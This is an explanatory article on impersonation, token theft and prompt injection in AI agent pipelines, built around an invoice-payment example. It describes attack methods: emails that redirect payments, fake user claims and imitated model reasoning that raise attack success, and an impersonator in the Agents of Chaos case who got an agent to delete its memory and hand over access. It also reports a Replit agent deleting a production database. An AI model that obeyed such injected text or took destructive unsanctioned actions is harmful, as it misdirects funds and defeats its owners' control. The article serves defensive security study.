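# Identity impersonation and token theft in AI agent pipelines

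## What an agent pipeline accepts as proof of identity

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a bank's payment interface. Companies often link several agents together. An agent pipeline is the whole chain of inputs, models, tools, stored memory and other agents through which a task passes. At many points in the pipeline, something has to determine who sent a message and whether the sender may have what they request. Attackers can exploit this through identity impersonation, which means getting a model or program to take them for someone else. They can also use token theft, which means copying a credential, a string of characters that lets software act on an account, and using it as its owner would.

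Identity impersonation and token theft are both older than AI. Agents make them more dangerous because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and because the same agent often holds credentials that let it act on what it reads.

### An invoice, from email to payment

Suppose a furniture maker buys wood from a supplier, Norbury Timber, and uses three agents to handle its invoices. The mail agent reads the mailbox that suppliers write to. The orchestrator, which divides tasks among the other agents and collects their results, decides what to pay and when. The payment agent makes the payments through the bank's payment interface. Ines, the finance manager, starts the work and is responsible for it.

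On Monday Norbury emails an invoice for £8,400. Ines uses the orchestrator's chat window to ask it to pay whatever falls due this week. The orchestrator asks the mail agent for open invoices, and the mail agent opens the email and returns a summary with the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and a bank account. The orchestrator looks up its stored notes on Norbury, which record years of ordinary payments, and hands the payment agent a task containing the amount and account number. The payment agent calls the bank, which transfers the money.

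Each of the three models works from its own context, the text it receives before it produces its next output. The mail agent's context holds the developer's instructions, the orchestrator's request and Norbury's email. The orchestrator's context holds its own instructions, Ines's message, the mail agent's summary and the stored notes. The payment agent's holds its instructions, the orchestrator's task and the bank's replies. The payment agent receives Norbury's account number after two models have copied it, but it never receives Ines's own words.

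Some tools in such a pipeline come from outside the company. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The furniture maker uses it to link the payment agent to its accounting software. A program called an MCP server sends the agent text descriptions of its tools and runs a tool when the agent calls it.

### Role tags and the instruction hierarchy

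A programmer who uses a model through a provider's interface sends a list of separate messages, each with a declared type. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen et al., 2026) explains that software turns this list into a single sequence before the model receives it, with special markers showing where a system message, a user message or a tool's output begins. Each marker is a role tag, which identifies the source of a stretch of text as the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, a tool or the model itself. The model receives the tags and the text they label in the same stream.

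OpenAI's Chat Completions interface puts a tool's result in its own type of message, while Anthropic's puts it in a labelled block inside a user message. Norbury's email might therefore reach one model as a tool message and another as a labelled part of a user message. He and colleagues count both as the same level, since the block's label still identifies the text as a tool's output.

The tags support a design that Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The paper compares the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full control of the machine, because a stranger's text could have as much authority as the developer's. The design gives system messages the highest privilege, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier outputs, and tool outputs. The paper's opening example resembles the invoice pipeline. An assistant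 reads an email for its user, finds an instruction in it to forward the whole inbox, and follows it.

To teach the ranking, Wallace and colleagues separated lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones from those that did not. For example, a car-selling chatbot should comply when a user asks it to speak Spanish. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never seen the instructions that did not fit. For web pages and tool results, they simplified by treating every instruction as one to ignore. The trained model resisted attacks much better, including kinds left out of its training, but it also refused some harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues note that a model that never followed any instructions in low-ranked input would be safe from injection but much less useful.

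An invoice is a request for money from an outsider, and the mail agent exists to act on such requests. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege by the trust that the system or its designer assigns to its source, and when instructions conflict, the one with higher privilege takes precedence. Suppose the email says that Norbury has changed banks and gives a new account. The new account number doesn't conflict with Ines's request that the orchestrator pay what is due, so a model that applied the hierarchy perfectly could still send £8,400 to a thief. This attack only requires the model to believe a false fact, unlike prompt injection in the strict sense, where text from a less trusted source gets a model to treat it as an instruction.

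The design also assumes that the tags are correct. According to He et al., both the model's training and the automatic reviewers that some products use to approve an agent's actions rely on this assumption. The tags come from the harness, the program around the model that assembles its context and executes its tool calls. When one agent hands a task to another, the harness typically presents the task to the receiving model as a user message, although another model wrote it. Norbury's account number thus enters the pipeline tagged as tool output and reaches the payment agent under the tag normally used for a human user. He et al. exploited this relabelling to make six coding-agent harnesses carry out harmful actions. Models can also misjudge correctly tagged text. In this error, known as role confusion, a model treats text as coming from the source it sounds like.

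### Text, channel data and credentials

In the invoice pipeline three different things can indicate who is speaking, and they differ in who can set them and who checks them.

A claim in the text is the weakest proof of identity. Anyone whose words reach a model's context can sign them "Ines" or add that finance has already approved the payment. The only check is the model's judgement of whether the claim is plausible, and an attacker can word the claim to seem plausible.

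Channel data is what the delivery system attaches to a message, such as the sender address on an email or the user ID on a chat post. If the chat platform attaches a user ID after Ines has logged in, a stranger cannot fake it just by typing it. A display name is weaker evidence because many platforms let users choose their own. The sender line of an email is filled in by the sending program. A receiving mail server can check whether the message really comes from Norbury's domain, but an intruder inside Norbury's own mailbox would pass that check too. Channel data can also lose its value if the harness copies the sender's address into the prompt above the body of the email. The model then reads the address as more text, and the body may contain a line that looks just like it.

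A credential is something that software outside the model verifies, such as a password, a digital signature or a token. The bank's server either accepts the payment agent's token or rejects it, and no phrase in an email changes the result. However, the check establishes only that the request carries a valid token, not why the agent made the request.

The principal is the person, organisation or program on whose authority someone acts. For the £8,400 payment, the principal is Ines, who acts for the company. Norbury may ask for the money but has no authority to release it, so it is not the principal. Authentication means checking who someone is, as when Ines logs in with a password and a code from her phone. Authorization means checking what that party may do, as when the bank confirms that Ines may approve payments up to £10,000. Ines would fail authorization if she tried to pay £80,000, even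 if she had logged in correctly.

### What a token proves

The payment agent needs access to the company's bank account, and Ines could give it her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password, usually in readable form, and gets far more access than it needs. Ines cannot revoke one program's access without changing the password, which locks out every program that uses it. A break-in at any of those programs exposes the password and everything it protects.

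OAuth, the standard Hardt edited, lets a program act with the owner's permission instead of the owner's password. The payment program sends Ines to the bank's authorization server, the part of the bank's system that issues tokens. She logs in there, so the program never sees her password, and approves its request to make payments. The server gives the program a code, which the program exchanges for an access token after proving its own identity. The program then sends the token to the payment interface with each request. Hardt describes authenticating the owner and obtaining the owner's authorization as separate steps, and the server must complete both before it issues a code or token.

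An OAuth grant is Ines's permission for the program to act on the account using tokens instead of her password. (Hardt uses "authorization grant" more narrowly, for the credential that the program trades for a token.) The access token has a particular scope and duration, such as payments from one account for one hour. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the program sends only to the authorization server. When the access token expires, the program uses the refresh token to get a new one with the same or a narrower scope. With a refresh token, the payment agent can pay on Thursday after Ines logs in on Monday, without her being present.

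*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard to Hardt's, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who possesses it can use in every way that any other possessor can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. This is the most important property for theft. If the payment agent's access token is a bearer token and a copy turns up in a log file, whoever finds the copy can make payments until the token expires. A stolen refresh token can be worse, because the thief can use it to obtain fresh access tokens if the authorization server does not also require the program to authenticate itself.

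Jones and Hardt list the main threats to tokens as forgery or alteration, disclosure of the information inside them, replay, and use at a server for which the issuer did not intend them. A digital signature guards against alteration, but it doesn't stop someone who finds a token in a log file from using it, because the copy is unaltered and its signature still verifies. An issuer can tie a token to a key that the thief lacks, or have programs exchange it for a more limited one at each step, but neither protection is part of the basic bearer scheme.

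### Impersonation, delegation and the confused deputy

The bank could record the £8,400 payment in two ways, and the difference matters to anyone who later investigates it. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call them impersonation and delegation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Under impersonation, the payment agent's token identifies only Ines, so the bank cannot tell that it is dealing with an agent. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both Ines, whose rights are in use, and the agent using them. The standard provides a field that can record a whole chain of such actors, from Ines through the orchestrator to the payment agent. The authorization server decides whether to issue a token of this kind.

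Impersonation in this sense is a legitimate arrangement that a company may choose for convenience. Its drawback is that a thief who uses the token leaves the same records as the authorised agent. If the bank's log shows only "Ines", nobody can tell from it whether Ines, her agent or an intruder made the payment. Delegation, which puts two names in the token, improves the record but does not by itself stop the payment, since a thief can copy and present that bearer token too.

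Neither arrangement helps when the right agent makes the wrong payment at someone else's request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic description of this problem, using the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the computing company Tymshare. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file for its debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

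Every identity in this story was genuine. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the customer and the company, with no way to express which it was using for which file. He considered having the compiler check file names, but found that each rule either missed sensitive files or blocked legitimate uses. Tymshare then added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A customer could then pass the compiler only files the customer had a right to use.

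A confused deputy is a trusted program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The payment agent closely fits this description because it has the company's authority to pay but takes the account number from an email whose sender has no authority over the company's money. The equivalent of Hardy's remedy would be a payment tool that accepts no account numbers, only references to entries in a supplier register that Ines controls. An email's sender could then request a payment to Norbury but could not change which account receives it.

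### Whoever can insert a message

Anyone who can insert a message into an agent's input can claim any identity or level of authority, just as a supplier can sign an email with any name. This is alarming only if such claims succeed, which assumes that the pipeline relies on a model to judge identity from the text.

Suppose a furniture maker tells its payment agent to pay an invoice once Ines in finance has approved it, and the agent looks for the approval in its context. Any text there that reads like her approval can then trigger the payment, wherever it came from. The model may still refuse, so these attacks are measured by attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. If the payment tool instead releases money only when the finance system has a record that Ines logged in and approved that invoice, an attacker can still send an email saying she approved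 it, but the tool will reject the payment.

The claim also misses two kinds of attack. First, an attacker may not need to claim any identity. If the payment agent accepts a new account number as a fact about Norbury, the bank authenticates the agent correctly but still sends the money to the wrong account, as in Hardy's story. Second, a thief who holds the payment token inserts no message into any model's context. In that case the bank's check fails, because it tests only whether the token is valid.

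### Where attacks enter the invoice pipeline

Security practitioners sort these attacks using the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) issued in December 2025. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to the list, and a review board with members from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST and the Alan Turing Institute assessed it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a post by three of the project's leaders (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), gives the final names of the ten entries and links most of them to a known incident or exploit, but has no figures for how often each kind occurs. The table below uses OWASP's codes and places each attack on the invoice pipeline to show what it would use in place of proof of identity.

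| Attack | Where it enters | What passes for proof of identity | Closest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Norbury's email, in the mail agent's context | The wording of the email | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack |
| Impersonated user | The orchestrator's chat window | A name or user ID that nobody verified | ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Stolen token | The bank's payment interface | Possession of the token | ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse |
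| Supply-chain compromise | The accounting connector that the payment agent loads | The connector's familiar name or source | ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| Memory poisoning | The orchestrator's stored notes on suppliers | Presence in the company's own records | ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning |
| Forged message between agents | The link from the orchestrator to the payment agent | Arrival over an internal link | ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
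| Rogue agent | The mail agent, after an attacker has taken it over | The agent's established place in the pipeline | ASI10, Rogue Agents |

In a supply-chain compromise, the attack arrives through software, tools or updates that the victim installs in good faith. Memory poisoning means planting content in an agent's stored memory that alters its later behaviour. For example, a false note that Norbury changed banks in March could misdirect payments for months after the attacker's email is gone. A rogue agent, in the sense that matters for impersonation, is one that works against the operator because an attacker compromised or introduced it. OWASP's entry also includes agents that go wrong with no attacker involved, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the example of an agent from the software company Replit. According to Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, that agent deleted a production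 database after inventing a maintenance task for itself.

The entry on identity and privilege abuse covers more of this topic than the others. Sotiropoulos illustrates it with a coding assistant that holds a powerful token for the code-hosting service GitHub. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover, and an attacker who can send that agent a request gets it to expose or delete a private repository. The same thing would happen in the invoice pipeline if the payment agent's token leaked into the orchestrator's context, because anyone whose text reached the orchestrator could then try to make it pay. *OWASP ASI03*, a summary of the entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, adds the examples of a low-privilege agent that relays valid-looking instructions to a more powerful one, and attackers who register fake agents under official-sounding names. A forged order to the payment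 agent could fall under this entry or the one on insecure communication between agents, depending on whether one looks at the authority it used or the channel it was sent through. OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its separate list for language-model applications in September 2026, together with an Agent Control Standard.

Another entry, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), concerns the person at the end of the chain. Sotiropoulos's example is also a supplier payment. A poisoned memory entry distorts an assistant's check of a payment against company policy, the assistant reports that it has verified the payment, and the finance operator approves a fraudulent transfer. If that operator were Ines, she would have logged in properly, and her approval would be genuine and within her limit, so the bank would have no reason to refuse it.

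## Prompt injection and how models judge who is speaking

Norbury's email reaches the mail agent under a tool tag, but the model may still follow an instruction in it. The model may have mistaken the text for a user's request, or it may have identified the source correctly and complied anyway. Its output alone cannot show which happened. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the models' internals and concluded that the models judged the source of a text mainly by how it sounded, and that the tag made little difference.

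### How a role probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, known as the token's hidden state. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property from the hidden states.

Chat logs would make poor training data for a probe that detects roles. User messages tend to be questions and requests, while tool outputs tend to look like web pages or data. A probe trained on chat logs might learn to detect questions rather than user tags, and its score then wouldn't measure the effect of the tag.

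Ye and colleagues solved this by keeping the words the same. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary text, many of them from web pages, from large training datasets. They made five copies of each passage, each wrapped in a different role tag: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning or its visible answer. They then trained the probe to predict the tag from the hidden states of the words inside it, leaving out the tag's own tokens. They added random filler text so that the probe couldn't use a passage's position to predict the tag. Since the words are identical in all five copies, the probe can learn only how the tag changes the model's internal state.

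The probe uses a token's hidden state to assign a probability to each role. Userness is the probability of the user role, and Toolness is the probability of the tool role. A token with 90% Userness has a hidden state much like those that real user tags produce. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

### Style against tags

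Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a short chat about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The model's reasoning scored 85% on the measure for reasoning, as expected. It still scored 83% when they deleted every tag. When they put the whole chat inside user tags, it scored 85% again and only 2% on Userness. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it also responded to the style of the reasoning when the tags were missing or wrong. Ye and colleagues infer that the model has one internal feature for "this is my reasoning", which both the tag and the style activate.

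The next test was closer to prompt injection. Ye and colleagues ran human-written messages from 200 conversations through four models, first in user tags and then in tool tags. If the tag alone determined how the models judged who was speaking, Userness in the tool condition would fall to about zero and Toolness would rise to about 100%.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
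|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. The tool tag had even less effect on text in the style of the models' own answers, which still registered as the model's own output 85% to 98% of the time. The pattern held through the layers of all four models.

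These were whole chat messages written by users, so they sounded like users. In 100 attacks where a command sat inside a web page, the command averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness, a much narrower margin. Even so, if a sentence in Norbury's email reads like one of Ines's requests, the model could give it much of the internal status of a real one, even though the harness tagged the email correctly. Writing style then serves as proof of identity, and anyone can copy it.

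System messages have a similar weakness, but the cue is position. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the context scored high on the system measure whatever its tag, while a correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens in scored only about 5%. Ye and colleagues also used the probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions, one from the system and one from the user, the model would follow. On 160 examples, the ratio of system to user scores reached an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A prediction based on length alone reached 0.59. The ratio therefore has some predictive value but leaves much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

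Willison (2026), the programmer who named prompt injection, read the work as confirming that models cannot reliably tell their own privileged text from untrusted input, but the experiments support a narrower claim. Ye and colleagues probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and they list larger models and cleaner separation between roles as open questions. Their probes are also linear, which assumes that each role corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. A model might record a text's source in a more complicated form that a linear probe would miss. In reply, Ye and colleagues point out that the scores predict which attacks succeed, and that tags, style and plain statements all change the same measure.

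### Why a plain claim to be the user works

The attack most relevant to agents is a false user command inside a web page. To study it, Ye and colleagues needed to vary how much a command resembled user text. Users have no uniform style to imitate or remove, so the researchers kept the command's wording fixed and changed only the text around it.

Ye and colleagues gave an agent running on gpt-oss-20b a command line, a folder containing a file of fake credentials, and the task of summarising a web page. The page contained an instruction to send the file to an outside server. They placed the same instruction in 212 different templates. Of these, 73 stated in plain words where the text came from, 42 copied the message formats of other models, 67 were small variations on such formats, and 30 were controls that claimed nothing about the source. The researchers measured the Userness of the instruction's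 words only, not the template's. They then ran 1,000 attempts, each combining a randomly chosen template with one of ten Wikipedia articles.

Templates that named the user as the source made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. When Ye and colleagues grouped the attempts by Userness, the agent sent out the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

Since the command was identical each time, the claim in front of it must have changed how the model represented the command. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the model's training. A user's message normally has a user tag, sounds like a user and appears where a user's message would, so the model could learn to treat any of these cues as the mark of a user instead of relying on the tag alone. In an informal write-up of June 2026, they compare this to guessing a stranger's profession from clothes and speech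 instead of asking for identification, which usually works but fails if the stranger is in disguise.

The history of role tags makes the result less surprising. Before 2022, people who wanted an answer from a model typed labels for the two speakers into the prompt. This worked because the model had been trained on many written dialogues and could continue one. Providers later turned the labels into tags that users cannot type, but models still respond to the plain-text versions.

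Templates that name the user may be better attacks for some reason other than Userness, so Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted success from both Userness and the role the template claimed. Userness, which is measured from the model's hidden state, still helped predict success, with a coefficient of 6.01 and a standard error of 1.30. For a given claimed role, a ten-point rise in Userness multiplies the predicted odds of success by about 1.8.

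This is good evidence that Userness predicts success, but weaker evidence that it causes success. The templates changed the text, which could affect the hidden state and the agent's decision separately. A more direct test would change the hidden state but not the text. The experiment also used only one model, one command and ten pages, and according to the June write-up, gpt-oss-20b separates the roles unusually well for this kind of probe.

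Role confusion can also arise without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude, Anthropic's model, writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real instruction. This matters for agents because people give permission through the user role. If the furniture maker's orchestrator wrote a line that sounded like Ines approving an invoice, it might later treat that line as her approval and act on it.

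### Text that passes for the model's own reasoning

Many current models write private reasoning before they answer and are trained to act on its conclusions. An attacker whose text passed for this reasoning would gain more influence than one who only impersonated a user. Ye and colleagues tested this on six OpenAI models from 2025 by placing text imitating their reasoning in user messages and tool outputs.

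On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the six models complied with at most 4% of requests sent plainly or with standard attacks. With the imitated reasoning, the average compliance rate rose to about 60%. The GPT-5 models complied 17% to 52% of the time, and the other three more than 80%. In the agent task, ordinary injections succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b (26%). Imitated reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

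To test whether persuasive arguments explained these results, the researchers replaced the justifications with absurd ones, such as a rule that depended on what the user was wearing. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. Restating the same arguments in ordinary prose cut success from 61% to 10%. On the probes' measure of reasoning, the imitation scored 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the restated version. Across 626 attempts, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest scores on this measure to 90% in the group with the highest.

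Ye and colleagues report that by June 2026 the leading closed models mostly resisted this attack. They suspect that the models now reject text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning, in which case the models would still be judging text by its style. A model that learns to discount text that reads like reasoning may also come to discount its own, and its written reasoning would then be a poorer guide to what it does next.

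### Perceiving a role or recognising an attack

Suppose Norbury's email asks the mail agent to send the customer list to an outside address, and the agent refuses. An observer couldn't tell from the refusal which of two reasons was behind it. The agent might refuse because the request came in an email, and an email has no authority to give orders. Ye and colleagues call this role perception, and it would work against any request, however it is worded. Or the agent might refuse because the request resembles attacks in its training. They call this attack memorisation, and it can fail when an attacker tries something unfamiliar.

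Ye and colleagues argue that current models rely on memorisation. Besides their probe results, they cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who found that human testers could reach attack success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect scores on standard benchmarks. Unlike benchmarks, which repeat attacks that developers already know, human testers keep changing an attack until it works. Memorisation also causes problems for the rightful user. A model that has learned to treat file uploads as suspicious will do so even when the user asks for one, so the model's guess about what is acceptable replaces the decision of the person with authority. For example, the payment agent might refuse to make an unusual but genuine payment for Ines.

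An outside test partly supports the role-confusion account. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares five ways of detecting injection from a model's internal state, including an adapted role probe. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 attacks on each of two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and scored how well each method distinguished the attacks from 1,000 harmless inputs. The role probe did better on attacks that succeeded (AUC 0.82 and 0.80) than on those that failed (0.63 and 0.76), as role confusion would predict. Measuring how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's original instruction worked even better on the successful attacks (0.95 and 0.89). The adapted probe measured resemblance to system text instead of user text, so this test is related to the original but does not replicate it.

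One result fits less well with the theory that injections succeed because models mistake who is speaking. Dong and colleagues studied 634 steps in which the small model Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a probe detected that the model had registered it. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did nothing to guard against it. These failures seem less like mistaken identity than a failure to act on a recognised risk, so better role perception alone would not prevent them.

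### Whether training is solving the problem

The opposing view is that developers are steadily training the weakness away, and results from 2026 support it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained through self-play, that the company uses to find weaknesses before release. OpenAI considers the usual robustness tests uninformative because its latest models score so well on them.

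Anthropic published more detailed figures in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies the model. One set comes from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. Single attacks against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 2.0%. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

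Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also tested the models with attackers that adapt. The next table shows the results for two Claude models with extended reasoning switched on.

| Setting | Model | Attempts that succeeded, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
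| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Operating a computer screen, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browser, 10 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
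| Web browser, 10 attempts per scenario | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its headline from the last row, and contrasted that result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Attackers broke none of the 129 scenarios in that row, but the test covered the whole product, with safeguards that include probes that inspect incoming tool results and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without those safeguards, attackers still broke 11 scenarios. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero in 129 is also compatible with a true rate of about 2% in similar scenarios.

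In the coding test, the 0.56% success rate amounts to about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, and an attacker may need only one success. The attack tool had trained on earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5, so an attacker who trained against Opus 5 itself might do better. However, Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they face, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection.

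Progress has not been steady either. VentureBeat reported from the Opus 4.8 system card that browser attacks on Mythos Preview, an earlier and more restricted Anthropic model, succeeded 5.9% of the time without safeguards. The Opus 5 card lists 29.7% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Both cards list 31.5% for Opus 4.8, so the test was probably the same. Results also depend on the setting. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but 200 attempts on a computer-screen task had a 78.6% chance of at least one success without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the new model matches or beats Opus 5 on every injection test it covers, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

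Tests run outside the AI labs show wide differences between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for each model and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 tries 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Gray Swan says it funds these public evaluations independently, though it also makes the attack tool that Anthropic used for its coding and computer-screen tests.

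Scores ranging from 2% to 94% on one test suggest that role confusion does not put all models in the same position, and that developers can do a great deal about injection. However, the security vendor PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 2.5% on Gray Swan's test. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, but its claim fits the pattern Nasr and colleagues found, in which new attacks succeed after old ones stop working.

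More training on known attacks does not always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) covers an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They used two automated tools to collect successful attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and retrained the model on each collection. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked that version in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, against 11 of 40 for the other, and three of the four set-ups showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute this to the tools rewording a few tricks, so that the model trained on thousands of near-copies. Forty tasks is a small test, but the result is what one would expect if the model had memorised the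 attacks it trained on.

The same team then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained the agent to check before each action whether it served the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the resulting models, but attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The agent also finished slightly more ordinary tasks than before, 64.95% against 61.86%, so it wasn't resisting attacks simply by doing less. This method complicates the choice between role perception and memorisation, because checking an action against the user's request doesn't require the agent to identify who wrote the text that suggested it. The check still depends on the agent identifying the user's request correctly, which an attacker who successfully impersonates the user could prevent.

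Opus 5 and Gemini 4 may have low attack success rates because they represent roles more accurately than the four models Ye and colleagues probed, or because they recognise a much wider range of attacks. Success rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, since either improvement would lower them. Ye and colleagues suggest running role probes before and after a defence to see whether it changes how the model represents the source of a text. The method needs access to hidden states, so the laboratories are best placed to use it on their closed models.

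The remaining success rate matters to the furniture maker whichever account is right. If each malicious email independently had a 0.2% chance of working, an attacker who sent 500 would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and somebody might notice 500 strange emails. But one success could do serious harm if the agent can make payments with no check outside the model, or can read a credential such as the token a software company uses to publish its updates.

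## Impersonating an agent's owner in the "Agents of Chaos" study

An attacker who deceives an agent even once can use whatever that agent can access. Each of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, ran continuously on its own virtual machine, with an email account, access to the chat platform Discord and unrestricted use of a command line. The agents were built on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat apps, tools, scheduled tasks and stored memory. OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions, personality, notes about its user and long-term memory in plain text files, all of which the agent can edit.

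Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both companies have since released newer models.

For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven main cases and five attempts that did not go as they expected. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail, because a single counterexample is enough to show a weakness exists. They also left some unsuccessful attempts undocumented, so the cases can't be used to calculate a success rate.

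OpenClaw's system prompt names the owner, but the model has no way to verify that a speaker is the owner. Often an attacker did not need to pose as the owner. The agents Doug and Mira carried out most of the commands that a non-owner gave them, and another agent, Ash, gave a different non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. The agents mainly refused non-owners when a request looked openly harmful, so an attacker had a reason to pose as the owner for those requests.

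### The same name in two channels

Ash's owner was a researcher called Chris. In case study 8, a non-owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash judged the requests suspicious, refused to cooperate further and said that such operations should go through Chris. The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Each Discord account has a permanent user ID, and Ash noticed that the ID had not changed and refused again.

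The same person, still using the name Chris, then opened a private channel with Ash. This time Ash accepted them as its owner. It agreed to shut down the system and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of its dealings with people. The impersonator also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access. According to Shapira and colleagues, Ash inferred the owner's identity mainly from the display name and the tone of the conversation, and made no further check.

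Ash's earlier suspicion did not carry over because it existed only in the shared channel's history. A language model keeps no record of its own between conversations, so it depends on the harness to supply earlier messages. Ash received none of them when the private channel opened, so it lost both its judgement that this person was suspicious and the evidence that had exposed the trick, a set of messages from the same user ID under another name.

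In the shared channel, Ash had noticed an account changing its name. Ash apparently had not compared the account's ID with a stored record of Chris's ID, since that check would have worked in the private channel too. OpenClaw's memory files persist between conversations, so a note about the suspicious ID could have been available in the new channel. But the model would have had to write the note unprompted and then act on it later.

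The agents resisted some impersonation attempts. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded through a private channel, where Ash accepted a display name as proof of identity. In another case, an agent rejected more than 14 variations of fake administrator tags and configuration commands from a researcher, commenting that "fake authority tags don't grant authority".

### What a pinned user ID leaves open

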